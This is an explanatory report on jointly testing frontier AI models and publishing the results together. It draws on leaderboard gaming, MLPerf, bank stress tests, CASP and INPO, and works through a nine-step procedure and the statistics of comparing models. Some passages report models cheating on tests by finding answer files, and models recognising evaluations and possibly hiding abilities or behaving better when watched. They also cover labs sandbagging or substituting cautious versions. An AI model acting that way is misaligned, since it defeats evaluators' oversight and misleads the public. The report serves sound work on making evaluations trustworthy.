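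Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck and the highest of many is likely to be a lucky one. If the margin of error is about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points above its true level.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other developers' models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Part of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

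Arena disputed much of the paper. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately. It estimated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was consistent with chance.

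Arena was right about the overlap, but that does not resolve the complaint. A developer that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance because the difference between them is random. The argument about new votes is stronger, since a lucky early score will drift back towards the true one if Arena keeps collecting votes on the released model. But the developer will already have had its launch-day press coverage by then.

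Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions. Arena adopted weaker measures. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, if a developer had privately tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all the votes behind the leaderboard.

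The April 2026 version of Arena's policy goes further. Any score that includes votes from private testing is now preliminary until enough new votes come in, however many versions the developer tried. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish and release the score. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. But developers may still test several unreleased versions, and Arena still sends them those results privately.

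These changes make a released model's published score more accurate, but readers still cannot see how many other versions did worse. That may be enough for a ranking of products on sale. The discarded versions matter more in a safety test, because a dangerous result in one of them may reveal a weakness that the released model shares.

### Do companies act on what others publish?

Complete publication would achieve less if companies ignored the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies respond to evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The team kept the 211 unfavourable findings that concerned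 an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. It found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

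The true rate of response is probably higher than 14%. For legal and commercial reasons, a company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsider who prompted it. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the companies would have behaved if nobody had published the findings.

The study also does not test joint publication. Most reports by outsiders are published one at a time, and a developer can choose not to respond to a single report. A joint release would make silence more noticeable, especially if a competitor with the same fault had announced a repair. That is a reason to expect more responses, but no one has measured the effect. The study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and energy. A central body could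 adopt a simple version by asking each developer for a written response to every serious finding and retesting the model later.

### Would rankings make matters worse?

Developers already compete on tests of general ability, and they advertise their position on Arena and other leaderboards at every launch. One objection to joint publication is that readers will turn any table of results into a ranking, and that companies will then compete harder. A more trustworthy ranking could increase the reward for coming first, which is a good reason for a central body to concentrate on safety tests.

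Competition over safety could be useful. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They argue that public comparisons encourage companies to improve, because doing badly damages a company's reputation and because a measure that a competitor has already adopted is shown to be practical. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, compared with the median of 18%.

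So far there is little sign that comparisons alone are enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies letter grades from A+ to F, and it is not the first index of its kind. Yet in July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review had found leading companies quietly retreating from some safety protocols. Public grades did not prevent this, though the companies might have retreated further without them.

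Comparisons could even help companies justify lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several safety policies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. Suppose a company's policy allows it to release a risky model if others on the market are just as risky. A joint report showing that a rival's model gives equally dangerous help would provide the evidence it needs. The central body cannot rewrite company policies, but it can set a limit before testing and make its main result whether each model exceeded that limit, not how the models compare. If both exceed it, neither company can claim its model passed because it was no worse than the other.

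Fixed limits also help with the second part of the objection, that rankings give false reassurance. If five models give forbidden help in 30% to 70% of attempts, the developer of the best one could truthfully advertise it as the safest model available, even though it fails nearly a third of the time. The scores from Stelling and colleagues are harder to misuse like this because the highest, Anthropic's, was only 34%.

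A complete report can mislead readers too. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high score for thorough documentation as proof that the tests were good. A central body would run the same risk if it published ten weak tests in full. Its neutrality might make the problem worse, since readers would have less reason to doubt the results.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* takes the objection further, arguing that evaluators let companies carry on until someone proves that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to prove that it is safe. It cites UK AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. A joint test would not meet this objection, because a model that passed every item could still be dangerous in ways that nobody had tested. But the objection applies at least as strongly now, when companies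 choose which results to show and readers know even less about what nobody tested. A joint report could at least list the untested risks beside the scores.

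## Which other fields test rivals together and publish the results at once?

Makers of AI hardware take part in MLPerf, a set of speed tests. Large banks undergo stress tests, and scientists who predict protein shapes enter a contest called CASP. In all three cases the organisers release the results together, but the law requires only the banks to take part. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations holds every American nuclear plant to common standards but keeps most of its findings confidential.

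| | MLPerf | Bank stress tests | CASP | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the test** | Groups of members | Supervisors | Organisers, using unpublished experiments | INPO |
| **Who runs it** | Each company, with competitors checking | The supervisor in the US, the banks themselves in Europe | Contestants predict, independent assessors score | INPO's staff and visitors from other plants |
| **Can a participant withdraw after seeing its result?** | Yes, under the 2024 rules | No, though one European bank blocked publication in 2011 | Contestants commit before anyone can score them | INPO publishes no results to withdraw |
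| **Who publishes, and when** | MLCommons, on one day per round | The supervisor, on one day | The organisers, around a meeting every two years | Nobody, in most cases |

### MLPerf

MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, so it compares chips and software, not the models themselves. MLCommons, a non-profit with more than 125 member organisations, manages it. Groups of members choose the tests. They start work on a new one about 28 weeks before the deadline and seek outside opinions on each proposal. Companies then run the tests on their own machines and submit their scores with the code that produced them.

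Companies that submit results to MLCommons check each other's entries. Under the rules used in May 2024, every participant receives a summary of all the scores half an hour after the deadline and must review at least one other company's entry. An objection has to cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break. If the review committee cannot agree, the participating companies vote, one vote each, even on objections to their own entries. MLCommons defends this as a "balance of interests", since the committee includes each company's competitors. It then publishes all the results at the same time, along with the code.

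In the same rules' example timetable, companies get a final chance to withdraw "some or all results" a week before publication, 19 days after they learn everyone's scores. A company can therefore enter a test, see that it has lost and remove its score. The committee would not tell readers, because its deliberations are confidential. Companies can also withdraw results from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark for systems that serve AI models to users. MLCommons' software for the benchmark lets them withdraw a whole submission or remove a single run, and the software's documentation gives no deadline for either.

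Late withdrawals may be rare. Kanter (2021), in *Congratulations!!! MLPerf Inference v1.0 results are live*, reported "over 2,000 submissions" in one round, of which MLCommons published 1,994. Some of the unpublished submissions may have failed the review rather than been withdrawn. Companies mostly select earlier, when they decide which tests to enter.

The April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, which tested how fast systems run trained models, shows how freely companies can choose what to enter. It drew 24 organisations, a record according to Kanter's *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was the only company to enter every new test. Its competitor AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the large model on which Nvidia posted its best numbers, and Intel concentrated on chips for workstations. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records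 with 288 GPUs* (2026) concludes that the results are only partly comparable and that each company presented the results that suited it.

Google did not enter its newest chip. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google had not entered its own chips in the previous inference round either. In a November 2026 round on training, Google published 10 results, some from its own chips and some from Nvidia's (Google, 2026). Nvidia was again the only company with a result on every test.

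A common test makes some losses harder to hide. In its own account of the April round, AMD reported that its chip beat Nvidia's B200 on one model by 11% and 15% in two scenarios, but reached only 91% and 82% of the speed of the newer B300. AMD could have left out the B300, but anyone could have looked up the figures. This is one example, and no study appears to have measured whether MLPerf generally makes companies more candid.

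MLCommons also controls how companies advertise their scores. It owns the MLPerf trademark, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* set conditions for using the name:

- Participants may not publish a score before the official release date.
- They may compare it only with compatible MLPerf scores, and must point out differences such as the number of chips.
- They must label any score that MLCommons has not reviewed as unverified.
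- They must take down an advertisement that breaks the rules within three business days of being told.

MLCommons can publicly name a company that breaks these rules, ban it from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. The rules forbid a company from misdescribing a win but don't require it to mention its losses. In April, AMD also advertised a result of 108% of the B200's speed, which it had obtained after the deadline, and noted that MLCommons had not verified it.

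MLCommons has dropped the common release date for its newest benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints. Companies can submit and publish at any time, because new AI models arrive every few weeks and MLCommons (2026) considered two rounds a year too slow for buyers and sellers. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, one aim is to let companies use the scores in product launches. MLCommons promised to keep the review by competitors, but companies no longer have to wait for it before advertising their results. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, announced that Nvidia's new system did more than ten times as much work per watt as the previous one. According to a footnote, the new system's result was provisional and could change in review.

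MLCommons takes a stricter approach with AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. It runs the official test itself and keeps the grading software private. Developers may practise on the same software, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow them to publish only official results. This prevents a company from advertising a lucky practice run. It also hides bad practice runs from the public, so a developer could keep adjusting its model until it expected a good grade.

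### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. The US Federal Reserve writes a scenario that includes figures for things like unemployment and house prices, and calculates each bank's losses with its own models. The European Banking Authority (EBA) sets a common method and scenario, but the banks do the calculations and their supervisors check them. Each authority publishes all its banks' individual results on a single day, the Federal Reserve every year and the EBA usually every two years.

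An American bank cannot withdraw, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires both the test and the publication of a summary. European law was once less clear. Two days before the EBA released its results in July 2011, the German bank Helaba refused to let it publish Helaba's figures. The EBA would not count some of Helaba's capital, and without it the bank would have fallen below the pass mark. The EBA published the results for the other 90 banks, eight of which failed. A 2013 EU directive now expressly allows supervisors to publish stress test results.

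The best-known evidence that publication matters comes from the US bank stress test of 2009, during the financial crisis. Supervisors examined the 19 largest banking companies and announced that ten of them needed another $74.6 billion between them. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) used share prices to show that investors had largely worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger gaps than expected did worse. The paper concludes that the results helped calm the panic by giving investors information they lacked.

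However, the US Treasury had also promised to supply capital to any of the 19 banks that couldn't raise it privately, so a bad result did not mean collapse. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017), which includes evidence from later, calmer years, found unusually large share price movements and heavier trading around the release of results, especially for riskier banks. Investors were still learning something from the results, although this does not show that the banks became safer.

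Publishing firms' results centrally may also prompt those firms to disclose more themselves. Bischof and Daske (2013), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Disclosure, and Stock Market Liquidity*, compared banks in the European tests with banks outside them. After supervisors published the tested banks' holdings of government debt, those banks volunteered much more information on the subject in their own reports. A similar effect among AI developers would make their system cards more informative between joint releases.

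Europe's bank stress tests also show how published results can mislead. Ireland's two largest banks passed the test in July 2010, and by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of 10.4% after a simulated recession, more than twice the required 5%. Three months later, governments had to break it up. The test had measured whether Dexia could absorb losses, but the bank got into trouble because others stopped lending to it. A joint AI test could fail in the same way if it found that models refused dangerous requests but didn't examine what they did when working unsupervised.

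Supervisors also have to decide how much to tell banks about the test in advance. The Federal Reserve long kept important details of its models confidential, partly so that banks could not arrange their business to suit the models. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that they had no fair chance to challenge calculations that determine how much capital they must hold. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments. AI developers could make the same complaint about secret test questions, but publishing the questions is riskier because a developer can simply train on them, while a bank has to change its loans and investments to exploit a known model.

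### CASP

Scientists have held CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Reading the order of the molecules is easy, but finding the protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP's organisers ask laboratories for unpublished shapes that they have found or are about to find. They give contestants only the order of the molecules, and the contestants must predict the shapes by a deadline.

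Independent assessors then compare each prediction with the laboratory's result, without knowing which group made the prediction. The organisers present the findings at a meeting in December, and the assessors publish detailed papers.

This order of events removes most of the benefit of withdrawing. A group can revise its prediction until the deadline, but it can't tell whether it is losing because it doesn't yet know the right answer. It can skip a difficult protein, but it then gives up the chance to score points on it, and the main rankings usually add up points over many proteins.

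One of CASP's main measures runs from 0 to 100, and on the hardest proteins the best group's typical score was about 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Other scientists accepted the result quickly because DeepMind could not have seen the answers or chosen the proteins. Nobody can say how much of the progress CASP caused, but it gave the field a trusted way to measure it.

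Participation is voluntary, and DeepMind did not enter in 2022. Many contestants built on AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had already released, so the contest still reflected the state of the art. If a leading AI developer stayed out of a joint safety test, readers would learn little about its model from its competitors' results.

CASP also has an advantage over most AI safety tests because its assessors can compare a prediction with a physical measurement. Assessors have to use their judgement to decide whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone build a weapon, even if the developer's name is hidden from them.

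### INPO and the case for confidentiality

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, so each company had a strong interest in how well the others ran theirs. Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute takes its title, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this shared risk.

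Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team watches operators at work, interviews them and reads internal records. INPO then grades the plant and gives its report to the company's management, but not to the public.

The argument for confidentiality is that reviewers depend on staff speaking candidly. A control-room operator who made a mistake, or who thinks the maintenance schedule is unsafe, may tell a visiting engineer, but is less likely to if the remark could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. If the reviews were published, managers would also have reason to coach their staff and restrict what visitors could see, so inspections would reveal less.

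A US federal appeals court considered this argument in 1992. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, had sought reports that INPO voluntarily gave to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The court allowed the NRC to withhold them, reasoning that people who supply information voluntarily may stop if the government releases what they would normally keep private.

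INPO applies pressure in private because it cannot embarrass a company in public. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others at meetings with their peers, competitors who understand exactly what a bad grade means. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

INPO probably helped improve the industry's record, but no one has isolated its share of the improvement. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much less common. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules and many plants changed owners. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, attribute a 10% improvement in operating performance to deregulation and mergers alone.

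INPO's confidential criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had far more effect after a regulator closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company a severe letter, and its leadership changed.

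The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reviews confidential, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to copy it in AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants, publishes its own findings and can stop a reactor, so the public does not depend on INPO for information. If AI developers set up a confidential review without an equivalent regulator, outsiders would have to trust the companies to act on the findings.

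The argument for candour also applies less to tests than to interviews. A review of how a developer trains its models, guards them against theft or handles internal warnings depends on whether employees feel free to speak, but a model's score on a fixed set of questions doesn't. A coordinating body could therefore publish test scores in full and keep interviews confidential.

### What AI developers could copy

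Developers could follow CASP's order of events without a law requiring it. They would agree to take part and hand over a fixed version of each model before anyone ran a test, with no right to withdraw afterwards. Copying MLPerf's late withdrawal date would be a mistake, because it would bring back the incentives in the earlier payoff table. However, MLPerf and CASP are voluntary, whereas American brokerages that deal with the public must generally join FINRA, their industry-run regulator.

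A coordinating body could also easily adopt MLCommons' control over advertising, either through a trademark or in the contract that developers sign. It could add a condition that MLPerf lacks, requiring any company that advertises one of its scores to show the rest beside it.

Review by competitors is harder to transfer. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find mistakes, but MLPerf's participants share their code with one another and later with the public. Sharing an AI safety test that way could be dangerous, because it may include instructions for attacking a model or making a weapon. The voting rules would also work badly in a small group, since two companies could often decide a vote among five participants but rarely one among 24. It would be safer to let each developer check the results for its own model and have independent assessors, like those who do the scoring in CASP,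 rule on its objections.

Bank stress tests depend most on legal power. Supervisors can demand data from a bank, publish the result if it fails the test, and make it raise more capital or stop paying dividends. A voluntary body could announce that a model had failed, but could not make the developer fix the model or take it off the market. It would need a contract that required developers to respond to a failure, or a government willing to act on the results.

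Shared tests also work better when they stay useful for a long time. Banks' capital can be measured in much the same way each year, and each new protein gives CASP a new question. MLPerf's organisers need about half a year to prepare a benchmark, and by then a frontier developer may have released several models. Safety tests can also lose their value when models learn to recognise them. A coordinating body would have to keep writing new tests in private while repeating enough old ones to show whether models were improving.

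Each absence would matter more in AI testing because there are so few frontier developers. When Helaba blocked publication, readers still had results for 90 banks. If one of six AI developers stayed out, readers would lose a sixth of the comparison, and possibly the most capable model. A developer that did badly would also stand out more than a weak bank. Eight banks failed the 2011 test, but in a group of six, only one developer might well have a dangerous result.

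## How would a joint test work, from choosing the tests to the day of release?

In a workable joint test, the labs would commit to publishing the results before anyone had them, the coordinating body would fix the tests before it received a model, and every result would come out on the same day. No source sets out this whole procedure, so the nine steps below combine rules that existing evaluators already follow with others inferred from how companies have gained an advantage in the past.

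### Nine steps and their loopholes

1. The labs sign one contract, which takes effect when all of them have signed. A lab could join for the good publicity and leave once it saw the tests, so the right to withdraw would end before the body revealed them. If a lab stopped cooperating later, the report would print "withdrew" in place of each missing score. The American standards agency NIST already has a similar rule in its testing programme for AI models. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, it posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation that submitted it. The programme's road map, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* (2026), shows that it began in July with three tests and one model. None of the three is a safety test, so the rule has yet to face a lab with an embarrassing result.

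2. The body fixes the tests and the analysis. Labs would lobby for tests that suit their models, so they could propose tests but the body would choose. It would then write down the prompts, settings, scoring rules and planned comparisons, a practice that scientists call preregistration. The governments' testing network, in International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), describes approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model starts. The prompts must stay secret, but the body could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits it. Preregistration also restrains the body itself. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that when another run costs almost nothing, researchers can keep changing the settings until they get the result they want, and readers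 never see the discarded runs.

3. Each lab freezes one version of its model. Meta's use of different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks shows why. The lab would enter a version that customers can already use, along with its filters and standing instructions, and confirm in writing that the two are identical. The body would then open an ordinary customer account and try some prompts that it could afford to reveal. If the answers differed by more than chance allowed, it would report that.

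4. Every lab grants the same access for the same number of days. A lab could hamper the testers with a slow connection, or study the questions as they arrived and train its next model on them. The contract would set a minimum quota, and the report would print any shortfall beside the score. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, already discloses when its access was inadequate. It also forbids developers to train on its tests, gives them only summary figures, and keeps a reserve of tasks that no outsider sees. If a model does much worse on the reserve, the other tasks may have leaked.

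5. The body runs the tests. Some models cheat, for instance by finding a file that contains the answers, and a tester who looks harder at one company's transcripts will catch more cheating there. The body would therefore check every model's transcripts at the same rate and hide the company's name from the graders. Ordinary faults matter too. In the joint exercise on AI agents that UK AISI helped lead, two models met software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, and two AI graders disagreed with human ones about 23% and 28% of the time. Hacking tests also need secure containment. After incidents in outside tests of its models, OpenAI announced a review of isolation, internet access, lowered safeguards and the conditions for stopping a test.

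6. Each developer checks its own results for errors. It has every reason to challenge wrongly marked failures and none to mention wrongly marked passes. Whenever an objection succeeded, the body would apply the same correction to every model's answers, including the passes. Objections would have a deadline, and the report would list them. Unlike MLPerf's participants, developers would not see their rivals' scores at this stage.

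7. The body seals the results. A lab that knew it had done badly could still ask for one more run, so the body would lock the file, publish its fingerprint and accept no new data. Each lab would write its comments before seeing anyone else's results. A seal should not delay a warning, however. If testers found an urgent danger, they would tell the developer immediately.

8. The body releases everything at the same hour. A lab could try to get ahead by announcing its best score the evening before, so the contract would forbid early announcements and require any later advertisement to link to the full table. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and for other evaluators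 to repeat it where feasible.

9. The body corrects mistakes in public. A lab could use a stream of small complaints to improve its score after the headlines had faded. The original figures would therefore stay visible beside the corrected ones, with a date and a reason, and each correction would again apply to every model.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, August 2026

A contract can forbid a developer from studying the test questions, but the evaluator has to trust it to comply, because prompts sent through an ordinary API reach the developer as plain text. The evaluator could keep the questions hidden by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and developers rarely let those leave their control.

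On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to test a model in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and Google cannot see the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google could not see the model's answers either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

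The test takes place in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in their memory so that even its owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the process. When one party starts the enclave, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it. Each party checks that this matches the software it expects before sending anything. The developer then uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and scoring code. Either party may black out trade secrets in its code, because a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

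Two evaluators used the system on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. These prompts covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. An earlier trial by Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024 had used only the old model GPT-2 and five questions, all of them public.

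The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence only that the method runs. Its security was also incomplete. Google could not rebuild the model from openly available components in time, so some of the code that ran it was proprietary and outsiders could not inspect it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave's protection also depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not colluding against the user. Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and a Google service verified the fingerprint. A coordinating body could reduce this conflict of interest by renting enclaves from a company with no model in the test.

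Another limit is that the pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together. An enclave that blocks outgoing messages is also poorly suited to testing an agent that needs the internet. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took a great deal of coordination. A joint test would need a separate code review for each lab.

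Even a perfect enclave would leave several of the loopholes open. The evaluator cannot see the weights, so a developer could upload an unusually cautious version of its model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove an evaluation had run on the relevant model, but until such chips exist, the body would still need its customer account. The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off, and the parties may agree to send the results to only one of them, so the coordinating body should start the enclave itself and receive the results directly.

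### Giving each model a fair test

The same settings can suit one model and handicap another, so a comparison can be unfair even when every model gets identical questions. In UK AISI's joint exercise, one model became less accurate as the testers raised the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, while the other barely changed. Testing both at the same high temperature would have made the first model look worse than it was.

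OpenAI distinguishes a controlled comparison from an attempt to find the most a model can do. In a controlled comparison, every model gets the same tasks, scoring and budget, and runs in either one harness or a small set of harnesses that the tester chose in advance. Such a comparison can understate what a model can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept track of it. To find a model's upper limit, the tester has to use the strongest credible setup for that model.

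A joint test of dangerous abilities needs both results. The body could first run every model on the shared harness, then spend the same number of staff hours and the same computing budget on improving each model's performance. The International Network recommends that graders always use the same criteria, but says prompts may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also warns testers not to tune their prompts on the questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. A final test of 400 questions would then require a total of about 1,330 to 2,000 questions.

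Developers know best how to get good work out of their models, which is one reason OpenAI warned against treating its 2025 results as like-for-like comparisons. OpenAI now advises evaluators on this and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own programming tool. The central body could accept such advice from every lab. But a lab that would rather its model look harmless than capable has a motive to give poor advice before a test of hacking or weapons skills, so the body should also try its own methods.

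Safeguards raise a similar problem. Suppose model A gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts with its filters on and 40% with them off, while model B does so in 5% and 6%. Model A is safer as sold, but far more dangerous if someone steals it or finds a way past the filters. SecureBio asks for versions with and without safeguards and discloses which it received. The joint report should show both figures for every model and never compare one lab's filtered model with another's unfiltered one.

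If labs give testers unequal access to their models' written reasoning, the more open lab could look worse. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. If a second lab refused, testers would find more planned deception in OpenAI's models simply because they could read the plans. The main comparison should therefore use only evidence available for every model. A separate part of the report would cover findings from the reasoning and list the labs that had withheld it.

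The products also differ in format, as the 2025 exchange showed, so the common tests should use only features that every product offers. If a feature that only some products offer is important enough to test separately, its results should be left out of the comparison.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. This measures whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they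 behave differently as a result.

OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, although its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of the test in 52% of samples, compared with none in a control condition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

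If one model recognises tests more often than another, the results can rank the two in the wrong order. Suppose models A and B both misbehave 2% of the time when they recognise a test. When they don't, A misbehaves 10% of the time and B 6%. If A recognises 80% of the tests and B only 20%, A's measured rate is 3.6% and B's is 5.2%. A looks safer, although it misbehaves more often in real use.

The body could reduce the problem by building tests from realistic material, and could print beside each model's score how often the model recognized that it was being tested. It would have to measure this rate separately for each model, because Li and colleagues found that questions that reveal recognition well in one model can work little better than chance in another. A lab could still train its model to stop mentioning tests, and the International Network cautions that a model's silence does not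 show it is unaware of them. No rule available now solves this problem. If recognition rates were high or differed widely between models, the body should publish the scores but decline to compare the models.

### Three labs, five tests

Suppose labs A, B and C each take five tests of 400 prompts. The invented figures below show how often each model failed.

| Test | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Differences that hold up |
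|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 1% | 2% | 2% | None |
| Help with hacking | 6% | 9% | 18% | C is worse than A and B |
| Disguised harmful requests | 22% | 12% | 18% | A is worse than B |
| Deceiving the user | 4% | 5% | 3% | None |
| Endorsing delusions | 10% | 7% | 9% | None |

Each lab does best on at least one test, but most of these leads are small enough to be luck.

On hacking, A failed 24 times out of 400 and B failed 36 times, a difference of 3 percentage points. Assuming the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400) + (0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 400), or about 1.86 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 3.6 points and a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 6.6. Because the interval includes zero, these rates do not support ranking A above B. At the same failure rates, it would take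 about 590 prompts per model for the interval to exclude zero.

A second problem is that more comparisons make a false difference more likely. Three labs form three pairs, so five tests produce 15 comparisons. If all the models were equally good and each comparison independently had a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The comparisons are not quite independent, because A's score on each test is used in two of them. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six comparisons showed a false difference in 19% of runs, below the 26% given by the formula for independent comparisons.

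A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. In the table, four differences pass the ordinary test and three pass the corrected one. The one that no longer passes is B's 6-point lead over C on disguised requests. In a real comparison of six models, Mandujano Reyes found five significant differences among 15 pairs, of which three remained significant after correction. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction.

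*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which gets more information from the same prompts. Suppose A and B both failed 20 of the same hacking prompts, only A failed another 4, and only B failed another 16. The interval for the difference then narrows to between about 0.8 and 5.2 points. That excludes zero, but the result is still not statistically significant after correcting for 15 comparisons. The body has to choose its method before it sees the results, because otherwise someone who wanted to show that A was safer could choose the question-by-question method and skip the correction.

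Near-duplicate prompts have the opposite effect. If 400 prompts consist of 20 questions, each worded 20 ways, a model that fails one version will probably fail others, so the test provides much less information than 400 separate questions would. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, accounting for such groups made the margins of error 1.4 to 2.1 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which makes their margins of error too narrow.

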